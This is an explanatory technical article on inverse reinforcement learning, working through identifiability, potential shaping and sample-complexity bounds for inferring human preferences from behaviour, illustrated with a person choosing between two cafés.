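# How Much Data Inverse Reinforcement Learning Needs to Infer Human Preferences, and When Cheaper Signals Suffice

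## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Given a record of a person's behaviour, a model of the environment and a model of how the person chooses, IRL infers a reward function, which is a numerical score over situations and actions that represents the person's preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well on it.

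People make inferences of this kind constantly. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who did much to start the field, gives an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An onlooker sees someone walk up to a cash machine, press some buttons and take the money, and concludes that the person is getting cash. If the person then steps back and does it again, the onlooker may wonder about withdrawal limits. Then a camera comes into view, and it is obvious that the person is acting in a film. The button presses were the same throughout, but a fact about the surroundings changed the conclusion. Much of the difficulty in planning data for IRL is deciding which of these facts someone has to record.

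### Where the question came from

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use his definition, in which the observer has to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

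Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms. Two of them need the agent's entire policy, meaning the complete rule that fixes an action for every situation. The third works from a finite set of observed behaviour, which Ng and Russell call the more realistic case, and this is where the number of observations starts to matter. (Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a score of zero everywhere always fits.)

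Ng and Russell preferred inferring a reward function to copying behaviour because the reward function describes a task more briefly than the policy does and carries over better to new settings. Ramachandran and Amir add that anyone who has the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes. For example, if a person's favourite café moves across town, a copied habit of turning left at the front door no longer leads there, but a reward function that scores cafés on coffee, quiet and walking distance still applies.

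Russell later proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values in general. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he imagined a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. He did not think this would be easy, since people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", but he was optimistic about data because most of what people have written, filmed or directly observed is about human actions. In the slides *AI: The Story So Far*, he made it a principle that human behaviour is the best source of information about human values.

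Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that IRL needs curated data, because a video or a history book does not come divided into situations and actions. They reach this conclusion even though they accept that any record of human behaviour is a potential source and that Facebook's logs alone hold trillions of data points. Wehner (2022), in *Data for IRL*, later asked what properties data must have for IRL to learn human values from it, and found that researchers other than Steinhardt and Evans had "widely neglected" the question. This was one researcher's judgment on a summer project, so it has limited weight as a survey of the literature. A reader commenting under *Data for IRL* suggested that the question had been neglected because IRL was so far from modelling people well that most of the remaining work did not look like data gathering.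 Another reader doubted that IRL was the right tool and expected other kinds of feedback, such as asking people to compare two options, to do better.

### The formal set-up

The standard description of the environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function. The states are the situations that the person and the surroundings can be in. The transition function gives the probability of each next state when the person takes a given action in a given state. In Steinhardt and Evans's driving example, the states are the possible positions and orientations of the car, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the physics of how the car responds. Together, the three are called a Markov decision process without a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

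A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the person took in them. IRL has to infer the reward function R, which nobody ever observes for anyone, so there is no known correct answer to check an estimate against. When training a program to recognise cats, by contrast, people can label the pictures.

Connecting R to the record takes a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns preferences and beliefs into choices. The commonest one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

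P(a | s, R) = exp(beta × Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a′, R))

Here Q(s, a, R) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Beta, sometimes written alpha or c, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random, and as beta grows they come closer to always taking the best option.

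Ramachandran and Amir make two further assumptions. The person is trying to collect reward and is not experimenting to see what happens. And the person's policy stays fixed over time, unaffected by what happened earlier. Given a fixed policy, they treat the recorded choices as independent, so the probability of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward function in the light of the record:

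P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The prior, P(R), is what the observer believed about the person's preferences before seeing any behaviour. It can be flat or encode a guess, such as "most states matter very little to this person". P(D) is hard to compute, but it cancels in the ratio of two reward functions' probabilities, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) observes that the method needs only these ratios. The output is a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the observer must act on a single reward function, planning for the average of that distribution minimises the expected loss.

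They tested the method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated agent had learned a policy reasonably close to the best one, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies built on them lost less reward. Neither agent had the Boltzmann formula built into it, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments did not test the method on people.

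The evidence for people is mixed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the exponential formula predicted human actions well or allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model. But Skalse and Abate say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the true relationship between what people prefer and what they do is much more complex than any behavioural model in use. Both views can be right, because a formula may predict a person's next choice well enough and still lead to the wrong inference about the preference behind it.

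### Ten evenings at the café

For example, a person goes out every evening to one of two cafés, one near and one far. The state is always the same, with the person at home at seven o'clock and both cafés open. The two actions are going to the near café and going to the far one, and each always succeeds. The choice affects nothing that happens later, so Q is just the reward of the outing, including the coffee, the company and the walk.

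Suppose the person truly prefers the near café by 1 unit of reward and beta is 1. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of choosing the near café as e / (e + 1), which is 73% (e is about 2.718). On the other 27% of evenings, the person goes to the far café despite preferring the near one.

Suppose an observer knows all this except the direction of the preference, and starts with even odds between two candidates, "prefers near by 1" and "prefers far by 1". A near choice has a probability of 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, a ratio of e. So each near choice multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers near" by e, and each far choice divides them by e. A week with five near choices and two far ones, in any order, leaves a lead of three and odds of e³, or about 20 to 1.

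Each near choice adds 1 nat to the natural logarithm of the odds, and each far choice subtracts 1. The average gain per evening is therefore 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 nats. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, which takes ten evenings to reach at that rate.

That figure is an average, and individual runs vary a good deal. After ten evenings, the odds exceed 100 to 1 only if at least eight of the choices were for the near café, which happens 47% of the time. An observer who keeps watching until the near café leads by five choices (odds of 148 to 1) needs just under eleven evenings on average, and sometimes many more.

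The number of evenings needed also depends on how many candidate preferences the observer considers. Suppose the person chooses near on seven of the ten evenings and far on three. This favours "prefers near by 1" over "prefers far by 1" by 55 to 1. But if the observer adds a third candidate, "no preference", under which each choice is a coin toss, the same record favours "prefers near by 1" over "no preference" by only 2.2 to 1. Ten evenings can be plenty for learning the direction of a preference if the observer is sure that it exists and how large it is, but far too few for learning whether there is much of a preference at all.

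Even for the easy version, the small number rests on things the observer was simply told:

- The options were known. If the far café closes on Mondays and the observer has no record of it, every Monday adds a near choice that is evidence of nothing.
- The person's beliefs were known. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed; an observer who credits this person with full knowledge would conclude that they wanted a walk.
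- Beta was known. The formula contains only the product of beta and the advantage, so in this example a strong preference followed carelessly looks just like a weak one followed with care.
- There was one context. Nothing in ten solitary weekday evenings tells the observer where the person goes with friends, and Wehner argues that which values apply, and how much each one weighs, changes from one context to another.
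- The person's tastes and habits were stable. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that people in an unfamiliar environment change what they do as they learn about it. Someone new to the neighbourhood may be trying both cafés in order to find out which is better, and exploration of that sort is just what Ramachandran and Amir had to rule out.

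A plan for collecting data from a real person has to replace each of these givens with a measurement or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

### Three meanings of "preference", and two kinds of data

So far "preference" has meant whatever score best predicts the person's choices. Economists call this revealed preference, and the café calculation uses only this sense. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that revealed preferences are a poor target for AI systems. They give information only about choices that people actually face. People choose things that harm them, and sometimes they want to harm others. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a person who could not afford the far café for years may have stopped wanting to go there.

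"Preference" can also mean what the person would endorse on reflection. Suppose the near café sells a cake the person has resolved to give up. They go there most evenings, and the reward function predicts this accurately, but at the end of the month they wish they had walked to the farther café instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. The answer therefore depends on when one asks, since the person may be content with the month of cake on Sunday but regret it by spring. The paper accepts this awkward consequence.

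What a system should act on is a further question. Should an assistant program that books a table pick the café the person will probably choose, or the one they will be glad to have chosen? Should it take into account that the person likes the near café partly because they enjoy tormenting a neighbour who sits there? *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are good evidence about those things but the wrong thing to aim at. Even if one rejects that view, getting from "this person would endorse X" to "the program should do X" requires an argument about what the program is for and whom else it affects, and observing the person for more evenings will not supply it.

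What counts as good data depends on which of these senses is meant. Direct data are observations trusted to reflect the preference in question, and they are scarce and hard to collect. A proxy signal is an observation that is easier to collect and stands in for direct data, such as a click on the café's menu, a star rating, or the habits of other people on the same street. The same observation can be direct data for one question and a proxy for another. Ten recorded evenings are direct data on which café the person will choose under those conditions, but a proxy for which café the person would endorse on reflection. Direct data on the second question might be a long conversation at the end of the month.

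## Deciding what the inference must be good enough for

How much data an inference needs depends on how the result will be used. The easiest goal is to reproduce the person's behaviour where the observer saw it, for example by predicting next week's choices between the same two cafés. Choosing well for the person in a changed environment, such as a month when the nearer café is shut, is harder. Recovering the reward function itself is hardest, since it would have to capture what the person prefers in any environment built from the same situations and actions. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that earlier work had mostly aimed to mimic behaviour in the environments at hand rather than to handle new tasks.

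For the two harder targets, a planner has to consider identifiability before the number of demonstrations. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for the intended use. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. The troublesome case, which they call experimental unidentifiability,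 arises when two reward functions fit everything the observer saw but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

### The feasible reward set

Take the most favourable case. The person is perfectly rational, and the observer knows their policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. All the reward functions under which this policy is optimal make up the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state its explicit form for tasks that end after H steps, using a result by Lindner and colleagues. A reward function r is feasible if and only if, for every step h, state s and action a,

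r_h(s, a) = −A_h(s, a) × 1{π_h(a | s) = 0} + V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a) × V_{h+1}(s′)

for some A that is never negative and some V that is zero once the task is over. The terms work as follows:

- π_h(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at step h. The factor 1{…} equals 1 for actions the person never takes and 0 for all others.
- A_h(s, a) is how much the person would lose by taking an action they avoid. Any size from zero upwards will do, because the record shows only that they avoided it.
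- V_h(s) is the total reward the person can still collect from state s onwards. Nobody observes it, and it is free to vary from state to state.
- The sum is the average of V over the states that may come next, weighted by the transition probabilities p.

Metelli and colleagues also keep all rewards between −1 and 1, which limits how large A and V can get. The all-zero reward always fits because it results from setting A and V to zero everywhere.

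The only thing that matters about the policy in the formula is whether the person ever takes an action, not how often, because a perfectly rational person takes only optimal actions. A perfectly rational person therefore reveals less than a slightly erratic one. Someone who goes to the near café every evening for a year shows that it is at least as good for them as the far one, but not how much better it is. If they instead follow the Boltzmann rule with a known beta of 1 and go to the near café on 73% of evenings, the observer can work out that it is better by 1 unit. But erratic choices don't help determine V, the term that causes trouble when the environment changes.

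### Two reward functions for the same evenings

Researchers call the freedom in V potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. In effect, shaping moves the reward for the same outing earlier or later. Over a series of moves, the added potentials cancel except those of the first and last states, so the best course of action stays the same.

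For example, suppose the states are home, the near café and the far café. Each evening has two steps. The person sets off from home, then sits in whichever café they reach. The way to the far café runs along a river, which the person enjoys. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

| | Set off for near | Set off for far | Sit in near | Sit in far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Reshaped reward | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

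The reshaped reward comes from the true one through a potential of 5 at the near café, 3 at the far café, and 0 at home and after the evening ends. Under both reward functions an evening at the near café is worth 5 in total and an evening at the far one is worth 4. A perfectly rational person always goes near, and a Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 goes near 73% of the time, whichever row describes them. No number of evenings can tell the two rows apart. (In the formula above, A for setting off towards the far café is 1 in both cases. The true reward has V equal to 5 and 3 at the two cafés, and the reshaped one has V equal to 0 at both.)

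Now the near café closes for a month. Anyone who sets off for it finds it locked and walks on to the far café by a street with no river. Only this one transition has changed, and the person knows about it. Under the true reward, setting off for the near café is now worth 0 + 3 = 3 and the riverside walk is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the person goes by the river. Under the reshaped reward, the totals are still 5 and 4, so a program that plans with it would keep sending the person to the near café.

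The reshaped reward could fairly be criticised for rewarding setting off when it should reward arriving. If the reward may depend on where a move ends as well as on the action, potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. But then the table needs a separate entry for "set off for near, arrive at far", and the old record contains no data on it because it never happened before the closure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, wherever the transitions have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value.

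States the person could never reach cause the same difficulty. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say that no number of demonstrations from one environment can reveal potential shaping or the rewards at unreachable states.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose the observer also watches during the closure, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known beta, so the observer can infer the difference in value between the options from how often the person chooses each. Before the closure, the near option was worth 1 more than the far one, counting both walk and café. During the closure, the near option is worth 1 less, and this difference comes only from the walks because both end at the far café. The near café itself must therefore be worth 1 − (−1) = 2 more than the far one, which rules out the reshaped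 reward, since it makes the cafés equal.

The observer still cannot detect a constant added to both walks, or another added to both cafés. These constants would matter if staying in became an option, because nothing observed in either month shows whether going out is better than staying in.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two environments are enough in general. They assume entropy-regularised experts ("expert" is the field's word for the person observed). Such a person maximises total reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which is a measure of how varied the choices are. The result is a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, and in the café example the two coincide. For one expert, every reward function that fits has the form

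r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

where T is the transition function and v can be any function of the states. Observed frequencies have replaced the unknown A, but one free number per state remains.

A second expert with the same reward function but different transitions supplies another equation of this kind, with its own v. Setting the two equal removes r and leaves a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. A constant added to all rewards is undetectable, so the system's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum. The rank depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so someone who knows those can check whether a planned pair of experts will suffice before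 observing any behaviour.

As with beta, recovering the scale of the preferences relies on knowing λ.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid of 100 squares, using simulated experts whose policies they knew exactly. In one environment, a random step to a neighbouring square replaced the chosen move 40% of the time, and in the other, 20% of the time. That difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Keeping the environment fixed and varying only the experts' discount factor was also enough.

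One person can serve as both experts. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as the environment changes, as happens when a café shuts. This seems safer for inferring one person's preferences, because using two people assumes they want the same things.

### How different the environments must be

The rank condition either holds or fails, and with real data, knowing that it holds can tell us very little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In one environment, the person's actions have no effect on where they go next. In the other, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is. Yet the reward function with its sign reversed, under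 which the person wants what they are actually avoiding, fits the expert in the first environment perfectly and the expert in the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, planning with the reversed reward falls 4.81 short of the best achievable score, when the reward for a single step is at most 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with a measure of the angles between the sets of shaping changes that the two environments allow, since wider angles limit how far an imperfect estimate can go wrong.

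Some environments are also more informative on their own than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments, A and B. Every reward function consistent with optimal behaviour in A is also consistent with optimal behaviour in B, but some that fit B do not fit A. Demonstrations from A were enough for both environments, while demonstrations from B left ambiguity that could cause failures.

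Amin and Singh give a good example of an informative change. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of these paths pass through square y, so an observer can't tell whether the agent likes y or is only passing through. In one layout with the walls moved, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead. This shows that y is rewarding and gives some idea of how rewarding it is compared with x.

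In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can set the transitions freely, even a perfectly rational agent's rewards can be identified up to scale and a constant, provided they depend only on the state. The experimenter finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Few people would let a researcher control their surroundings this way, but researchers can get a weaker version of that control by choosing which naturally occurring changes to record.

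Adding people instead of environments can also help, if they share a reward function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) intersect the feasible sets of several imperfect demonstrators. More data never enlarges the intersection, and one of their guarantees requires only that the demonstrators cover enough situations, even if none of them is close to optimal. However, the method needs a stated level of imperfection for each demonstrator.

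### What stays hidden, and when that is harmless

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing experts in any number of environments cannot identify the reward function when the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. Since the person cannot make it rain, adding a bonus for every rainy evening to their reward function would not change their choices. We can learn from their behaviour that they prefer the near café when it rains, but not whether they like the rain.

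The inference only needs to cover preferences that matter for the program's task. A program that picks cafés doesn't need to infer whether the person likes rain, but one that advises on moving to another city might.

Rolland and colleagues give a milder condition for generalising to a specified new environment. Watching an expert there must reveal nothing more about the reward. If this holds, every reward function that fits the old data also gives optimal behaviour in the new environment. They tested this on a windy grid where the agent's actions don't affect the wind direction. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, a fifth revealed nothing more about it, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern.

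The milder condition applies only if the planner can say what will change. Otherwise, choosing well in a changed environment is about as demanding as recovering the reward function. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimal behaviour carries over to every small change in the transitions, and to any limits on what the person may do, only if the data identify the reward up to a constant. Their 2024 paper relaxes this slightly by showing that demonstrations from one environment can be enough for nearby ones if some loss is acceptable.

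Assumptions can replace data here. Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm's investment decisions, in which two environments left the reward far from identifiable. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital stock and investment), the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly. But such an assumption may be wrong. Suppose the observer of the café-goer assumes that only the cafés matter, not the walks. The observer then attributes the near café's lead of 1 to its coffee and predicts that the person will be indifferent during the closure, when in fact the person prefers the river.

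Restricting the form of the reward can also make the inference more sensitive to small errors. Metelli and colleagues show that if rewards may depend only on the state, a tiny error in the estimated transitions can move the feasible set by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without this restriction, small errors move the set only slightly.

If neither more data nor a defensible assumption is available, someone still has to pick a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they treat the feasible set. Some methods use any reward function from the set, which often fails in tests. Others plan for the worst reward function in the set, which can be too cautious, or average over the set. They prefer averaging, but show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours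 some policies over others, even though it seems neutral.

Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, data are good enough for a use if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same answer for that use. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment they came from. One exception is error-free comparisons between courses of events, which give only an order of preference and so cannot determine choices between gambles. The all-zero reward also fits a perfectly rational person's behaviour, but it makes every policy optimal, so a method has to exclude it even when the goal is only to reproduce behaviour.

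All of this presupposes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

| Target | Kind of data required | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour where the observer saw it | Demonstrations from that environment | Potential shaping and rewards at unreachable states, both harmless for this use |
| Choose well in a specified new environment | Demonstrations from enough environments that the new one would identify nothing further | Whatever makes no difference in the old environments or the new one |
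| Choose well under changes nobody can specify | As for the reward function itself, unless the changes are small and some loss is acceptable | A constant |
| Recover the reward function | The same preferences at work in two or more sufficiently different environments, or a defensible restriction on the form of the reward | A constant, and the scale if λ or beta is unknown; without a restriction, also the value of anything exogenous |

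## Estimating how many demonstrations are needed

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to estimate a reward function to within a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Because data is limited, a planner has to know this number even when the available environments would identify the reward function in principle.

Theorists have proved several bounds on the sample complexity of IRL. The best-known ones count observations of the environment, such as where an action leads, and assume the person's behaviour is already known, so they don't bound the number of demonstrations needed.

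### What the early bounds count

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper bound of order n² log(nk) on the number of samples their method needs, where n is the number of states and k is the number of actions. The method starts with the person's complete policy and looks for any reward function under which that policy is optimal in the real environment. It has to estimate only the transition function, using samples of moves from one state to the next. These samples contain no information about anyone's preferences, and in the simulations a program generated them by picking actions at random.

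The short formula omits two quantities that can matter more than n and k. One is the margin between the person's action and the second-best action, measured in the state where the two are closest, with rewards scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The bound grows in proportion to 1/margin². In a simulation with five states and five actions, the margin was about 0.0032, so n² log(nk)/margin² comes to about 8 million moves. The method succeeded in almost every trial once it had slightly more moves than that. If the best two actions are exactly tied, no finite number of samples guarantees success.

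The other quantity is the probability of reaching the least accessible state from the starting state in one step. The full theorem divides by this probability, which can't exceed 1/n when there are n states to reach. So the bound really grows at least as fast as n³.

A lower bound is a number of samples below which every method fails on some problem. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) derived a lower bound of order n log n, where n is the number of states, by constructing a family of problems that look almost alike but need different reward functions. As before, the samples are moves and the policy is known. For 1,024 states, their formula implies that after about 830 moves any method still has at least an even chance of picking the wrong problem.

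The two bounds are too far apart to plan with. For seven states, seven actions and a margin of 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 moves and the upper bound, even without its constants, is about 19 million. Komanduru and Honorio tested five IRL methods on this case. All of them failed more than half the time near or below the lower bound and started to improve only well above it.

### The cost of learning the world

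Metelli and colleagues set a harder goal, which is to estimate the whole feasible reward set. For tasks of H steps with S states and A actions, they prove that in the worst case any method needs a number of samples of order

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

The estimate is accurate to within ε if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and step, and vice versa. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so ε = 0.1 is 5% of the range. δ is the maximum allowed probability of missing this accuracy.

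The factors come from the following:

- **S × A × H** is the number of entries in the transition table, with one entry for each state, action and step. If the environment works the same way at every step, the H copies merge into one, and H³ becomes H².
- **H² / ε²** reflects how errors spread. A mistake about where an action leads affects all the reward still to come, which can be up to H steps' worth. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving ε takes four times as many.
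- **log(1/δ) + S** is the cost of one entry. An entry is a list of S probabilities, one for each state that might come next, and the method has to get the whole list right. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison.

For example, suppose an observer describes each situation by ten yes/no facts, such as whether it is raining or whether a friend is coming along. If every combination can occur, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With five actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ samples. Each additional fact doubles S and roughly quadruples the total, so ten more facts multiply it by about a million.

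These figures leave out large constants. The exact theorem requires H to be at least 12 and δ to be at most 1/32. With H = 12 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound including its constants is about 180 million samples. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple method that samples every entry equally often, and their upper bound for it in the same case is about 6 × 10¹³ samples. The two bounds match "up to logarithmic factors", meaning that they grow in nearly the same way, but here they differ by a factor of more than 300,000. They are therefore more useful for predicting how the number of samples changes when someone adds a fact or halves ε than for estimating the number itself.

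All these samples are of the environment, and a planner can often get the same information elsewhere. In the café example, a map and the opening hours would be enough. Getting the information is harder when the state includes facts about the person, such as how tired they are, because no map or timetable gives the probability that a walk will tire them out.

### The cost of learning the person

In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues show that learning the policy takes far fewer observations when the observer already knows the transitions. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation at the same step, one observation of each combination of situation and step is enough, or H × S = 10,240 observations in the example.

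If the person is indifferent between several optimal actions and alternates among them, the observer has to watch long enough to see each one. The number of observations needed then depends on how often the person takes the rarest of these actions. If they take it at least 10% of the time, the lower bound is about 36,000 observations, and the simple sampling method is guaranteed to work with about 2.5 million. As this minimum frequency approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, because the observer can never rule out an optimal action that the person almost never takes.

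Even 10,240 is a lot for one person. That figure also applies only if the observer can put the person into any situation at any step and see what they do, which theorists call access to a generative model. Someone watching a real life has to wait for situations to arise. Covering all the combinations would take 28 years at one new combination per evening, and almost three years at ten per evening with no repeats.

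### Why the worst case overstates most tasks

The bounds of Metelli and colleagues hold for the hardest problem of a given size, and they note that an analysis adapted to easier problems is still missing. Their accuracy requirement is also strict because it applies equally to every state, including a snowy public holiday when a friend is visiting and the near café is shut, even if that happens once a decade. They note that someone who can only watch trajectories would have to relax this requirement, for instance by weighting errors by how often a policy visits each state.

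In the worst case, states also share no structure, so an observer who learns what a person prefers on rainy Tuesdays learns nothing about what they prefer on rainy Wednesdays. This assumption is far too pessimistic for most human preferences.

In one respect, the formula underestimates the samples needed. Estimating the reward to accuracy ε guarantees only that planning with it over H steps incurs a loss of at most order H × ε. Over ten steps, ε = 0.1 allows a loss of order 1, and lowering that to 0.1 by reducing ε would take a hundred times as many samples.

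### What structure saves

The café example shows how much shared structure helps. The person prefers the near café by 1 unit, beta is 1, and the observer knows beta but not the size of the preference. Each evening provides 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 units of Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. After N evenings, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(0.197N). After ten evenings it is 0.71, nearly as large as the preference itself. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 127 evenings, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 510.

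Suppose ten yes/no facts might change the preference, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. The number of evenings the observer needs depends on how they assume the facts combine to affect the preference.

| Assumption about the ten facts | Numbers to estimate | Evenings for a typical standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of them matters | 1 | 127 |
| Each one shifts the preference by a fixed amount | 11 | 1,400 |
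| Each one and each pair shifts it by a fixed amount | 56 | 7,100 |
| Every combination is a separate case | 1,024 | 130,000 |

These figures are rough because they treat every evening as equally informative, when an evening on which the preference is very strong provides less information about its size. But the pattern is reliable. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many separate numbers the reward function contains, so an extra fact adds greatly to it only if it introduces many new numbers. The last row amounts to 356 years of evenings and the second to just under four years.

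The 11-number model's need for fewer demonstrations is useful only if its assumption holds. If rain matters to this person only when they are alone, the model will estimate an average effect of rain that is wrong both for evenings alone and for evenings in company. More evenings will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

A short list of candidate reward functions is a more drastic restriction. With two candidates, reaching odds of 100 to 1 took ten evenings on average. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, reaching those odds for the true one against all the others combined takes 11.5 nats of evidence instead of 4.6. If evidence against every wrong candidate accumulated as quickly as it did in the two-candidate case, 25 evenings would be enough on average. The number of evenings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the list has to include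 the true reward function.

### How fast the error shrinks

Most recent theory assumes structure of this kind and counts observations of the person. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as coffee quality, noise and walking distance. The observer knows the environment and the entropy weight, which plays much the same role as beta. The paper measures how far the behaviour predicted by the estimated reward differs from the person's behaviour over whole trajectories, beyond the difference that even the best weights would leave. This excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n. Reducing the excess tenfold therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations under the new guarantee, rather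 than a hundred times as many.

The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each direction of error by how strongly it affects behaviour. If noise and distance always go together in the record, the person's choices can't separate the two weights, and an error that trades one off against the other adds little or nothing to the total. So the fast rate doesn't help to identify preferences that can't be inferred from behaviour in that environment.

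Their guarantee does not require the person to visit every state reasonably often, and it holds even when no set of weights fits the person exactly. In that case the estimate approaches the weights that best predict behaviour, which may not be the ones that best describe the person's preferences. They also prove that in deterministic environments where some set of weights fits exactly, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

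Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer rewards without a short list of features. Their method estimates the person's policy, then picks the reward function with the smallest average squared value among those that would produce that policy. They weight errors by how often the person is in each situation. If a model with D adjustable numbers can describe the policy, the squared error shrinks roughly as D/N, where N is the number of recorded choices.

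Consecutive choices resemble each other, so N must be divided by the time the person's situation takes to become nearly independent of where it started. Someone whose circumstances change only with the seasons provides few independent observations in a year, however many choices an app records.

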